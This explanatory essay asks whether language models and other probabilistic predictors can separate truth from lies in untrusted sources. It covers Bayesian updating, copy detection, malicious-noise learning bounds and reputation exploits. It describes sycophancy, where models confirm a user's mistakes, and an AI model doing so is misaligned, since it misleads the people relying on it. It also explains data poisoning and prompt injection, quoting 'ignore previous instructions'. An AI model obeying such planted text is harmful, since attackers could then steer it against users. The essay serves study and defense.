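# Can probabilistic prediction models reliably tell true from false in untrusted information?

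## What it means for a predictive model to handle untrusted information

A predictive model is a machine-learning system that assigns probabilities to data it has not seen, such as tomorrow's rain, the next frame of a video or the next word of a text. Language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, predict words. People now ask them factual questions, and the models' answers draw on web pages, documents and messages whose authors may be mistaken or lying. Information like this, which the receiver cannot check directly, is untrusted input.

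Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether probabilistic prediction is suited to handling untrusted information. Some hold that probabilities are the right tool for weighing doubtful testimony. Others answer that a model trained on text learns what people write rather than what is true, and that anyone with a website can change what is written.

### The case for probabilities

Suppose a system stores statements as facts, and one source reports that a bridge is open while another reports that it is not. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. "The bridge is open" implies "the bridge is open or the moon is made of cheese", and adding "the bridge is not open" then implies that the moon is made of cheese. Working databases avoid this only because their designers have added a rule for discarding one of the two statements, such as keeping the newest or the one from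 the highways agency. The system then relies entirely on that rule to judge sources.

A probabilistic system can instead record that source A said the bridge was open and source B said it was not. These records don't conflict, because both are true whether or not the bridge is open. The system then has to infer which state of the bridge, combined with which habits of the two speakers, best explains what they said. Each statement is therefore evidence about both the world and the speaker. If the bridge turns out to be shut, the system gives A's later reports less weight.

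The most developed version of this idea is the "Scientist AI" of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, many of them at the research organisation LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) proposes rewriting all training text before a model sees it. Direct measurements, program outputs and proofs go in as plain facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a named source asserted something at a certain place and time. In the paper's example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ states that the Earth accelerates constantly upward at 9.8 m/s². The training data would record only that the society wrote this. Whether the claim is true is a separate, hidden variable, and the system must estimate its probability from how well the claim fits with everything else in the data.

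A further rule keeps the system from merely learning who says what. Whenever a source asserts X, the component that proposes explanations must include "X is true" among the candidates. A single fact can then explain why many unconnected sources say the same thing, and Bengio and colleagues expect such explanations to be favored because they are shorter than a separate explanation for each source. They call this expectation an empirical premise and do not prove it.

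Even the strongest version of the claim is about a system that nobody has built at scale. The paper gives requirements for the rewriting step but no finished algorithm. It also requires that nobody has curated the data adversarially, and it puts attacks through data selection outside its scope. Bengio and colleagues do argue that their design should make data poisoning (planting false or harmful material where a model will take it in) less effective, because a planted record is evidence only that somebody wrote it. They add that this does not rule out attacks that shift the training data systematically or fool the rewriting step.

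*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) gives only limited support to the claim that predictive models can tell true from false, because its case for statistical learning from messy text concerns noise rather than deception. Google had released word-sequence counts from a trillion words of unfiltered web pages, full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, and the three Google researchers judged that the collection's size outweighed these faults. They were pessimistic about lying. Discussing the Semantic Web, a scheme for publishing data in formal languages that programs can exchange, they wrote that sound inference takes true premises to true conclusions, but that there was no established method for dealing with mistaken premises or "actors who lie, cheat, or otherwise deceive". They did not say that statistics would solve either problem, and they expected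 the scheme to work best among honest people who correct one another.

### One source, one update

The arithmetic behind this is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a claim is true after seeing a piece of evidence. The rule combines the claim's probability before the evidence (the prior) with how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

If 20 of 100 claims are true, the prior for any one of them is 20%. Suppose a source asserts a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. It asserts 16 of the 20 true claims and 16 of the 80 false ones. Half of the 32 claims it asserts are true, so hearing it assert a claim should raise a receiver's probability for that claim from 20% to 50%. Many people find this low for a source that looks "80% reliable", but false claims outnumber true ones four to one, so the source makes as many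 wrong assertions as right ones. Of the 68 claims it does not assert, only 4 are true, so its silence on a claim should lower the receiver's probability to about 6%.

The calculation is shorter in odds form. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by the likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.2 = 4, gives even odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1−p)) rise from −1.39 to 0. With several sources, each adds its own term, provided they err independently and do not copy one another.

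The likelihood ratio also shows why a liar can be useful. A source that asserts 20% of true claims and 80% of false ones has a ratio of 1/4, so its assertion should lower a receiver's probability that a claim is true from 20% to about 6%. A source that is equally likely to assert a claim whether it is true or false has a ratio of 1 and leaves the prior unchanged. Philosophy News' *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, reposted from the Blog of the APA, gives the example of a man who likes to pass for an insomniac and always understates his sleep. If he claims three hours, a listener who knows the habit learns that he slept more than three, but the listener learns nothing if the man has no idea how long he slept and picks a number that sounds low.

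All this assumes that the 80% and the 20% are known. In practice, a receiver has to estimate them, usually from the source's record, and most problems with untrusted input come from making that estimate.

### Two ways for a probability to be good

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that claims given 80% turn out true about 80% of the time. Freiberger (2025), in *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*, separates calibration from accuracy, since a model could state its chance of error correctly or misjudge it, whether it is often right or often wrong. Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones.

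The 100 claims above show that a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between true and false claims, and vice versa. A forecaster who ignores the source and gives every claim a 20% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated, since 20 of the 100 claims are true, but has no discrimination. Another forecaster might give 60% to every true claim and 50% to every false one. This ranks the claims perfectly but is badly calibrated, because none of the claims given 50% is true.

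The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so a lower score is better.

| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 20% every time | Yes | No | 0.160 |
| Says 60% for true claims, 50% for false | No | Perfectly | 0.232 |
| Updates on the source (50% or 6%) | Yes | Partly | 0.118 |

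The forecaster with the perfect ranking gets the worst score of the three, which is a reason to look at more than one measure when a study reports how good a model's probabilities are. Calibration alone is weak evidence that a model can tell true from false. A model can be well calibrated by giving every claim of a general type a probability equal to the share of such claims that are true, without distinguishing the true ones from the false ones.

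### What text prediction rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They split an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. In an example from Philosophy News, the text "I knocked my pencil off of my" might lead the model to give 50% to "desk", 10% to "table" and 5% to "notebook". The training program then computes a penalty, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that penalty. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

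What this penalty favours can be worked out exactly. Freiberger's example, which she calls simplified because any current model gets it right, is the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Imagine that in some kind of text 70% of writers complete the sentence with "Sydney" and 30% with "Canberra". If the model gives "Sydney" a probability q, its average penalty is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

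and this is smallest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which is at q = 0.7. The ideal predictor says "Sydney" with 70% probability. It is calibrated perfectly, about what people write. And if somebody publishes enough pages to raise the share of "Sydney" to 90%, the ideal prediction rises to 90% as well. The objective has no term that would separate a propaganda campaign from a discovery.

The main reply to the case for probabilities is that a model trained to imitate text also learns to imitate its falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built from questions that people commonly get wrong, called these errors "imitative falsehoods" and judged that making models larger was unlikely to fix them. *Truthful AI* (2021) argued, while calling the claim speculative, that language modelling without modifications was unlikely to produce truthful systems because the training text contains so many untruths.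 *AI Deception* (2023) argued that imitating text is a different goal from modelling the world accurately. The models these works examined, GPT-3 and GPT-4, are long out of date, but the argument is about the training objective and does not depend on them.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which first set out the Scientist AI, Bengio and co-authors accept that carefully calibrated inference does not by itself prevent deception and bias. We want to know whether X is true, but a text predictor estimates whether someone would say X. Instructing a pure imitator to "only make true statements" does not help much, because in human writing such instructions are sometimes followed by falsehoods from people who are lying or mistaken, and an accurate imitation would include those too. This is why the 2026 design does not start from an existing language model.

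One defense of ordinary language models deserves more weight than it often gets. A model predicts each token from all the text before it. Writers of atlases say "Canberra" far more often than people chatting about holidays do, so a model that predicts both well must carry information about what different kinds of writers say. It must also carry a good deal of information about the world, since knowing the facts helps it predict a match report or a page of worked sums. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward for results), that a system would have to build a model of the world to reproduce trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton disagreed. He argued that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, and that these systems can predict what a person would say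 but not what will happen. He also argued that they have no ground truth, because their setup contains no definition of the right thing to say.

The two positions are closer than they sound. A text predictor could learn a lot about which claims are true, because that information lowers its penalty, and still output "Sydney" whenever the context looks like one where people write "Sydney". The disagreement is about whether anything makes the system report the truth when the likely text is false. Pretraining does not make it do so, at least not directly.

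A source can be informative without any concern for the truth, as long as its outputs vary with the truth. A thermometer has no concern for the temperature, but people rightly rely on it because its readings vary with the temperature, so their likelihood ratio is far from 1. The man guessing at his sleep is uninformative because his number does not vary with how long he slept, and his lack of concern matters only because it leads to that. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) holds that AI systems cannot make truthful claims at all, since they output exactly what their architecture and data dictate. As an argument about reliability, this would also rule out thermometers, which output exactly what their construction dictates. The essay on Philosophy News concludes that because language models are indifferent to truth, users should keep to what they can check for themselves. But a model that has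 no concern for the truth may still give answers that vary with it, and whether they do, and by how much, has to be measured.

### What post-training changes

A freshly pretrained model continues text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers turn it into one through post-training, which Freiberger describes in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, people write ideal answers to many prompts, and the developers train the model further on these prompts and answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

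This partly answers Sutton's complaint, because there is now a definition of a better answer, though only in terms of raters' approval. Raters presumably prefer true answers when they can tell which ones are true, so the training pushes towards truth in those cases, but otherwise towards whatever sounds right. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that such training rewards confident assertion whether or not the model has any basis for it, as when a model states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar.

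Rewards can also come from a check that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Patel brought up mathematics, where models had by then reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is computation, while the empirical world has to be learned from its consequences. This distinction matters a great deal for untrusted input, because a proof's correctness does not depend on who wrote it. A training program cannot check whether a minister took a bribe, and the evidence consists almost entirely of what people say.

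Post-training also makes "the model's probability" ambiguous. Freiberger asked ChatGPT for the capital of Equatorial Guinea and how sure it was. ChatGPT answered Malabo, with 99% confidence rather than 100% because the country is moving its capital to Ciudad de la Paz. The model generated that 99% as text, so it may differ from the probability the model assigned to the token "Malabo", and either number could be calibrated while the other is not.

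### Where untrusted input enters

Outsiders can reach a deployed language model through its training data, through the documents it retrieves, and through the user's own words.

Text in the training data changes the model's parameters. Its influence lasts for the life of the model and reaches every user, and its claims do not stay attached to their authors. *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, observes that someone who searches the web to confirm a model's claim may find only pages that were already in the training data, in which case the pages' agreement with the model is not independent confirmation. Judging from Galactica, a model trained on some 48 million scientific papers and related texts, choosing better training text does not solve the problem. Galactica still made false claims in an authoritative tone and cited papers that do not exist,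 and its developers soon withdrew the public demonstration. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which recounts the episode, concludes that such systems need outside verification, with each statement tied to an identified source and someone checking that the source supports it.

Retrieval, which fetches documents to go with a question, ties statements to sources. Each document arrives with an address and often a date, which give the model some basis for judging it. But retrieval also makes attacks easier, because an attacker needs only one page that the search engine ranks highly, rather than enough text to shift the statistics of the whole web. The page may contain commands as well as claims. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes something like "ignore previous instructions" into a document, and the model may act on it because it receives instructions and documents as one stream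 of text. The Scientist AI design would instead record that some source wrote those words, without treating them as an instruction.

Users introduce untrusted information, often in good faith, when they paste an email or ask a question that contains a false premise. Post-training on approval makes this information harder for models to handle because it encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A model may therefore confirm a confident user's mistake instead of correcting it.

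### Error, bias and attack

Sources can be wrong in different ways, which affect the numbers in Bayes' rule differently. An honest but fallible source, such as a tired clerk copying dates, makes mistakes that don't serve anyone's interests. Its rates of true and false assertion stay fairly steady, so a receiver can estimate them from past cases and use them on new ones. The worked update above fits this kind of source well.

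A biased source leans in one direction. Suppose a manufacturer says its product is safe in 95% of cases where it is safe and 70% of cases where it is not, and admits a fault in the rest. For a receiver who starts at 50%, the manufacturer's assurance raises the probability of safety only to 58%, while an admission of a fault lowers it to 14%. The receiver can manage this kind of bias if it knows the direction and size. The bias becomes a problem when the receiver mistakes it for random error, or when most of the available text leans the same way.

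A deliberate attacker does not have fixed rates. Suppose a source behaves for a year exactly like the one in the first example, asserting 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and then asserts one chosen claim regardless of its truth. A receiver that has learned the old rates raises its probability for that claim from 20% to 50%. It should have stayed at 20%, because the source would have asserted the claim whether or not it was true. The receiver read the record and did the arithmetic correctly, but it assumed the source would keep behaving as before, and the attacker deliberately broke that pattern on the one claim that mattered.

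"Reliably" could mean right on average or, more strictly, right on each topic, including obscure ones with few independent sources. A model that is right 99% of the time on the topics that make up nine tenths of its questions, and 59% of the time on the rest, is right 95% of the time overall, but it is wrong 41% of the time on those remaining topics. Bengio and colleagues also look beyond the average. They argue that, with enough computation, cases where their predictor is highly confident and the ideal Bayesian calculation is not would become vanishingly rare. This compares the predictor with an ideal reasoner that has the same data, and if someone has rigged the data, that reasoner may be confidently wrong too.

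The hardest standard is to be right against an opponent who adapts. The Communications of the ACM piece borrows the term "safe operating range" from engineering. Chip makers raise the clock speed until errors appear, then tell customers to stay below that point. The piece reports that nobody had managed to define such a range for language models, and suggests that testing might instead yield an overall rate of false output. Either figure would describe the inputs the testers tried. Unlike heat or clock speed, an attacker who can query the model as often as he likes will search for the inputs they left out.

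## What can be proved about learning from sources that may lie

The update from 20% to 50% used one source. Suppose three sources with the same record independently assert the claim. Each assertion multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 16:1 and the probability to about 94%. But if two of the sources copied the third, they would have repeated the claim whether it was true or false, and the probability should stay at 50%.

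A receiver who does not know about the copying still arrives at 94%. The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly but enters 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 as the probability that all three sources would assert the claim if it were false. With the copying, that probability is 0.2. Each further copy multiplies the receiver's odds by 4, so anyone who can put the same claim on ten websites can raise the receiver's probability above 99.99%.

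One defense is to assign a probability to copying. In the last column below, the receiver thinks there is a 10% chance that all the sources copied a single original.

| Sources asserting the claim | All independent | All copies of one | 10% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 50% | 83% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 50% | 69% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 50% | 53% |

In that column, more agreement eventually lowers the probability. If twenty independent sources each assert 80% of true claims, all twenty would assert a given true claim only about 1% of the time, so when they all do, copying is the more likely explanation.

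### Shared mistakes

Copiers are easiest to recognise by the mistakes they share with other sources. In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) give the example of five sources that list the employers of five database researchers. Source 1 has all five right. Source 4 copies source 3, and source 5 copies source 3 but adds an error. A vote among the first three sources gets four researchers right and ties on the fifth. Adding the two copiers makes the vote wrong on three of the five. The sign of copying is that sources 3, 4 and 5 list the same wrong employers. Sources 1 and 2 also agree on three researchers, but both are right about those three, as one would expect of two sources that know the answers.

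Their formulas show how much more strongly a shared mistake suggests copying than a shared correct answer does. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer to a question with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0004. If one copies the other, the probability is about 0.16, which is 400 times as high. A shared correct answer is only 1.2 times as likely if one source copies the other. A true-or-false claim has only one possible wrong answer, so the ratio for a shared mistake falls to about 4. Copying is therefore much harder to detect from yes-or-no claims than from names, dates or figures.

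Real copying is also more complicated than one site copying another. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) mentions several sources copying the same original, copiers copying other copiers, and Twitter users presenting other people's observations as their own.

Finding copiers by their mistakes is circular, because the receiver must already know which answers are mistakes, and the purpose of finding the copiers is to work out which answers are right.

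### Estimating truth and reliability together

The same circularity affects reliability. A receiver could count each source's errors if it knew which claims were true, and could apply Bayes' rule to the claims if it knew the error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate both when neither is known. Its setting was patient records, where observers make errors and nobody has the "true" response to compare them with. The method, expectation-maximization (EM), starts with a rough guess at the truth, uses it to estimate each source's reliability, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats.

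*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) analyses a simple version of the problem in which each source has a single reliability r, the probability that each of its answers is right. The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented example with five sources and six claims (T for true, F for false).

| Source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | r, round 1 | r, round 2 | r, final |
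|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | T | F | T | F | T | T | 73% | 88% | 100% |
| B | T | F | T | F | T | T | 73% | 88% | 100% |
| C | F | F | T | T | T | F | 57% | 53% | 50% |
| D | T | T | T | F | F | F | 57% | 53% | 50% |
| E | T | F | F | F | T | F | 67% | 70% | 67% |

The first guess at each answer's probability is the share of sources that gave it. Four of the five sources agree on each of claims 1 to 5, so the majority answer starts at 80%. On claim 6 only A and B answer "true", so "true" starts at 40%.

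A source's reliability is then the average probability of its answers. Five of A's answers have a probability of 80% and one has 40%, so A's reliability is 73%. Two of C's answers have a probability of 20% (claims 1 and 4), three have 80% and one has 60%, so C's reliability is 57%.

The next step applies Bayes' rule to each claim, starting from even odds. On claim 6, A and B each multiply the odds of "true" by 0.73/0.27, or 2.75. C and D each divide them by 1.31, and E divides them by 2. The result is 2.2 to 1, or 69%, so the majority has already lost. In the second round A and B rise to 88% and claim 6 to 95%. The numbers settle with A and B always right, C and D no better than a coin, and claim 6 true. (Gao and Zhou hold the estimates slightly away from 0% and 100%, because an estimate that reaches either end can never move again.)

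All this depends on the sources making their errors independently once the truth is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption, and describes the model as simplified but very useful. In the table, A and B agree on all six claims. Two excellent independent sources would do that, but so would a mediocre source and its copy, and the method rates either pair highest. If we delete B's row as a copy and rerun the method, claim 6 ends at about 50%.

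Dong and colleagues therefore added copy detection to the loop, so that each round re-estimates the true values, the accuracy of each source and the probability that one source copies another. Web-scale fact-extraction systems later used loops of this kind. Dong and colleagues tested theirs on author lists from 877 online bookstores, covering 1,263 computer-science books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 random books. Simple voting found the right author list for 71% of them. Accuracy rose to 79% when stores were weighted by estimated accuracy, 83% when copies were discounted without that weighting, and 87% with both. Being copied often was not a sign of quality, since a vote among the ten most-copied stores was right for only 58% of the books.

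The result is encouraging, but the bookstores were careless rather than hostile. None of them had a reason to hide its copying, and the questions had many possible wrong answers, both of which make copying easier to detect.

Even without copying, joint estimation can do worse than a plain vote. Gao and Zhou compare the two methods. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sources are always right and the rest guess. The guesses mostly cancel out, but chance still makes the majority wrong about 16% of the time, and with far fewer experts the vote is close to a coin toss. Joint estimation does far better in this example because it can identify the experts by their agreement with one another. It needs enough claims to learn from, and the proof assumes more claims than the square of the number of sources.

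In the other situation, sources report on a common topic and a rare one. Half of the sources are 80% right on the common topic and guess on the rare one, and the other half are the reverse. Joint estimation gives each source a single score, which mostly reflects the common topic, so on the rare topic it gives most weight to the sources that are guessing. A plain vote weights all sources equally and gets both topics right as the number of sources grows. A source's good average record can therefore mislead a receiver on a rare topic even when no source is lying.

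### The mirror image

Suppose every claim has the opposite truth value from the one the method found. Then A and B are always wrong, C and D are still right half the time, and E is right a third of the time. The answers in the table of five sources fit these reversed truth values exactly as well as the original ones.

If a claim is true and a source has reliability r, the source answers "true" with probability r. In the mirror image, the claim is false and the source has reliability 1 − r, so it answers "true" when it makes an error, which also has probability r. Every entry in the table therefore has the same probability in both cases, and so does the whole table. More claims from the same sources, however many, would not help, because each new answer would also fit both cases equally well.

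Choosing between the two solutions requires information from outside the table. Gao and Zhou's algorithm finds two solutions, and they choose between them by assuming that the sources' average reliability is above one half. In the example, the average is 73% in one story and 27% in the other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, face the same problem with more than two possible answers, where the calculation recovers each source's error pattern but not which label goes with which answer. They assume that, averaged over a group of sources, the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one, though no individual source has to be accurate.

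This amounts to assuming an honest majority, which the receiver cannot confirm from the answers alone. It could instead use a known base rate. If it knows from elsewhere that only 20% of claims of this type are true, it can rule out an explanation in which 80% are. It could also check a few claims itself. If it finds that A was right about claim 1, it can rule out the explanation in which A is always wrong. If the sources are less consistently right or wrong, it needs several checks, but still very few compared with the number of claims they help to settle.

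When a question has many possible answers, the truth can get the most votes even if well under half of the sources give it. Honest sources tend to agree because there is only one true answer, while independent mistakes are spread over many wrong ones. Liars can remove this advantage by agreeing on a lie beforehand.

### How much lying a learner can tolerate

Learning theory treats lies as corrupted training examples. The classic result is from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. For example, a program might have to learn which mushrooms are edible, and it can ask for examples of edible or poisonous ones. With probability 1 − β it gets a genuine example, and with probability β an adversary supplies whatever he likes. The adversary knows the correct rule, the program and its internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

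Kearns and Li proved that if the program must keep its error rate below ε, whatever mixture of mushrooms it may face, then β must be smaller than

ε/(1 + ε).

A program can learn to an error rate of 10% only if fewer than 9.1% of its examples are malicious. For an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.99%. More data or a better program doesn't raise these limits.

The proof compares two worlds that produce the same examples. In one, red mushrooms are edible and yellow ones are poisonous, and in the other the reverse is true. White mushrooms are edible in both and make up 90% of the edible ones. The program requests 110 edible examples. If red mushrooms are edible, it receives 90 white and 10 red genuine examples, and the adversary adds 10 yellow fakes. If yellow mushrooms are edible, the 10 yellow examples are genuine and the 10 red ones are fake. Either way, the program receives 90 white, 10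 red and 10 yellow examples. The adversary does the same with the poisonous examples. Only 10 of the 110 examples (9.1%) are fake, but the program has no way to identify them, so any rule it produces will misjudge a tenth of the mushrooms in at least one of the two worlds.

The bound is fairly close to what is achievable. Kearns and Li show that, for simple families of rules, a learner with enough data and unlimited computing time succeeds whenever β is below ε/4, or 2.5% when the error rate ε is 10%.

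Random mistakes are much less harmful. If labels are wrong at random, a learner with enough examples can tolerate any error rate below 50%, because the correct label is still the more common one for every type of mushroom. The same learner could succeed when 40% of labels are wrong by accident and fail when 10% of examples are chosen to mislead it. This is why the success of statistical methods on messy web text, which Halevy and colleagues described, does not carry over to dishonest text.

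In Kearns and Li's model, chance decides which examples the adversary may replace. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare this adversary with one who chooses which examples to corrupt and can therefore remove the honest examples that would expose him. They find that the result differs greatly depending on whether the learner must handle every possible distribution of examples or one fixed distribution.

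An average error rate can also hide the damage an attacker cares about. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that the classic work, including Kearns and Li's, assumes an adversary who wants to raise the overall error rate, whereas many real attackers want errors on particular cases. Suppose 0.1% of a learner's examples are malicious. By the argument above, the adversary can cause an overall error rate of about 0.1%, and he can concentrate all of those errors on red mushrooms.

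### When liars outnumber honest sources

Statistical estimation has a similar limit when half the data is corrupted. Suppose a receiver wants to estimate an average, and half of its data points lie around 10 and the other half around 50. One half is genuine, and the other is a copy of it that somebody has shifted. No calculation on these numbers can show which half is genuine.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, asked whether such symmetries are the only obstacle. They let a fraction α of the data be honest and make no assumptions about the rest, which an adversary may choose after seeing the honest points. In this setting, called list-decodable learning, the algorithm may return a short list of estimates, and it succeeds if at least one is close to the truth.

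They showed that if a fraction α of the data is honest, a list of about 1/α entries is enough for estimating an average. If 10% is honest, the list has about ten entries. If at least 51% is honest, one entry is enough. Fake points that resemble the honest ones can shift the estimate only a little, while those that differ a lot form a separate cluster that the algorithm can treat as another candidate. A fake cluster has to be about as large as the honest group to be a plausible alternative, and only about 1/α groups of that size fit into the data.

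The receiver then has to choose from the list. In what Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning, it can do so using a few data points that someone has carefully checked. The number of checked points it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. If each one ruled out half of the remaining candidates, four would be enough for a list of ten. A small amount of trusted information can thus make a large dataset useful even when most of it comes from dishonest sources.

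The guarantees are weaker for some problems. The best entry on the list becomes less accurate as the share of honest data shrinks, and the guarantee Charikar and colleagues prove for averages permits about three times as much error with 10% honest data as with 50%. For the standard task of separating two classes of points with a line, their guarantee is so loose that a predictor giving every case 50% would satisfy it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so even a receiver who used trusted points to pick the best entry got a poor estimate.

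Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, applied the same thinking to people who rate things, such as students grading one another or customers writing reviews. A manager wants to find the best items, but only a fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the manager does not know which ones. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. Because reliable raters roughly agree on the ranking, they form one large cluster, and at most 1/α clusters can be that large. The manager personally rates a few random items and checks which cluster agrees with those ratings.

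In Steinhardt and colleagues' analysis, the number of items the manager has to rate depends on the accuracy the manager wants, but not on the total number of items. Halving the tolerated error requires about four times as many checks by the manager and sixteen times as many ratings from each rater. The checks are necessary if reliable raters are in the minority, because dishonest raters could copy the pattern of the honest ratings but shuffle which item gets which score, and the manager could not tell the two groups apart from the ratings alone. In the algorithm, the manager rates items only after everyone else has finished, so that dishonest raters cannot adapt to the checks.

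The adversary must not be able to influence the checked items. A receiver that checks a claim against a site the liar also controls has only added another untrusted source. In Charikar and colleagues' model, the checked points must also be a fair sample of the honest data, so checks on one subject do not necessarily help with another.

### A source with a perfect record

Counting past successes seems a natural way to judge a source. Suppose a receiver starts by treating every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the source is then right s times out of n, the receiver should expect its reliability to be (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 50 correct answers out of 50, this is 51/52, or about 98%. If the source then asserts a claim that the receiver considered 20% likely, the claim's probability rises to about 93%.

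An attacker exploits this formula most effectively by telling the truth until the one claim that matters, because his lie has the most influence when his record is best.

The receiver can allow for this by assuming that one in 20 sources with such a record is an impostor, who would assert this particular claim whether or not it was true. The probability that the claim is true then falls from 93% to 78%. With these numbers, even a million correct answers cannot raise it above 83%, because a patient impostor would have built up the same record. Allowing for impostors also means that the receiver gives less credence to honest sources when they report something surprising but true.

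Dawid and Skene treat a source's reliability as fixed, but in economists' models of strategic communication, the source chooses what to say based on its motives. If a seller faces no penalty for lying and always wants the buyer to believe that a product is safe, he will call it safe whether or not it is, and the buyer should ignore him. His claim is informative only if he shares some of the buyer's interests or has something to lose by lying.

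The risk of losing a good reputation can keep a source honest, but a source may also build one to exploit it later. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes a result from the economics of repeated games, that an agent may profit from building a reputation for being a type of person it is not. To see when such a source would lie, suppose that being trusted earns it 1 unit a day, that one exposed lie ends this income for good, and that it values each day's income at 95% of the previous day's. Its future income is then worth 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 19 units. The source will lie if a lie would gain it more than 19 units and tell the truth if it would gain less. If only half of all lies are exposed, the threshold drops to 9.5 units.

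A source can tell the truth about small things for years and then lie about the first big one, without any change of character. Its record is good evidence about claims with similar stakes, but not about claims with much higher ones. A source that is about to close, or that can start again under a new name, has no future income to protect and may lie even when it gains very little.

One response is to limit the harm liars can do without trying to identify them. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol for a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. It lets honest members interact reliably while limiting the damage from each malicious or incompetent member. In the worst case, each user's total loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions, so the average loss per interaction shrinks over time. This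 suits restaurant recommendations or small favors, where people can absorb a few losses, but it is less reassuring for a single claim on which a great deal depends.

Attackers do not always need a track record of their own. Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, describe public claims as resting on chains of testimony, inference and institutional certification, and argue that speakers can exploit the commitments that normally make such chains trustworthy. A lie that enters near the start of a chain may reach the receiver through people who are all honest and have excellent records, so scoring the last speaker would not reveal it.

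### Do these results apply to language models?

Language models do not run any of these algorithms. They have no table of sources and claims, and no step in their training estimates which sources are reliable. The impossibility results apply to them very differently than the guarantees do.

The mushroom argument and the mirror image both rely on two worlds that would produce exactly the same text. A model trained on that text will give the same answers in both worlds, however large it is, so these arguments apply to every possible learner. But real text contains much more than statements for or against isolated claims. If the standard chemistry textbooks were wrong about everything, factories would fail and engineers would write about it, so a liar promoting false chemistry would have to fake the engineers' writing too.

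Much less text depends on who founded a small company, or on whether a minister took a bribe in private. A liar can change the few pages that mention such a fact and leave everything else unchanged, so a model that is very hard to mislead about chemistry may still be easy to mislead about the minister. The impossibility results therefore matter most for claims with few connections to anything else.

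The specific numbers do not carry over to language models. Kearns and Li's 9.1% is a worst case over all mixtures of examples, not an estimate of the share of false web pages at which a language model breaks down. The share of honest text also varies widely by topic. If 95% of a million web pages are honest but only 40 of them mention a certain company, somebody can publish 41 false pages about that company and outnumber the honest ones, while the overall honest share stays at about 95%. Experiments are needed to find out how many planted documents it takes to change a real model.

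The positive results depend on conditions that training text does not meet. Websites copy extensively from press releases, encyclopedias and one another, so their errors are far from independent. Deleting word-for-word duplicates would leave the paraphrases. Charikar and colleagues' algorithm can return ten candidates, which can then be narrowed to one using a trusted check, whereas a chatbot usually gives a single answer.

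A model might learn something like joint estimation without anyone programming it in. Dawid and Skene's method works because a hidden truth explains why good sources agree, and a network that represents such a hidden truth can better predict the next source's answer. Training therefore favors such a representation but doesn't guarantee it. If the text fits both stories equally well, the model also cannot learn from it which value of the hidden variable means "true". Answers that people or programs have checked could settle this during post-training, much as the manager's own ratings do for the crowd. But checked answers in mathematics are not representative of claims about ministers, and Gao and Zhou's example of two topics shows how a reliability estimate from a common subject can fail on a rare one.

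Retrieval is closer to the theorems' setting because a system can compare answers from different sites. But ten pages about one question provide only one answer per site, while Gao and Zhou's proof would require more than a hundred claims from ten sources. The system would need to get the sites' track records from somewhere else. Whether most of the ten pages are honest also depends on the search ranking.

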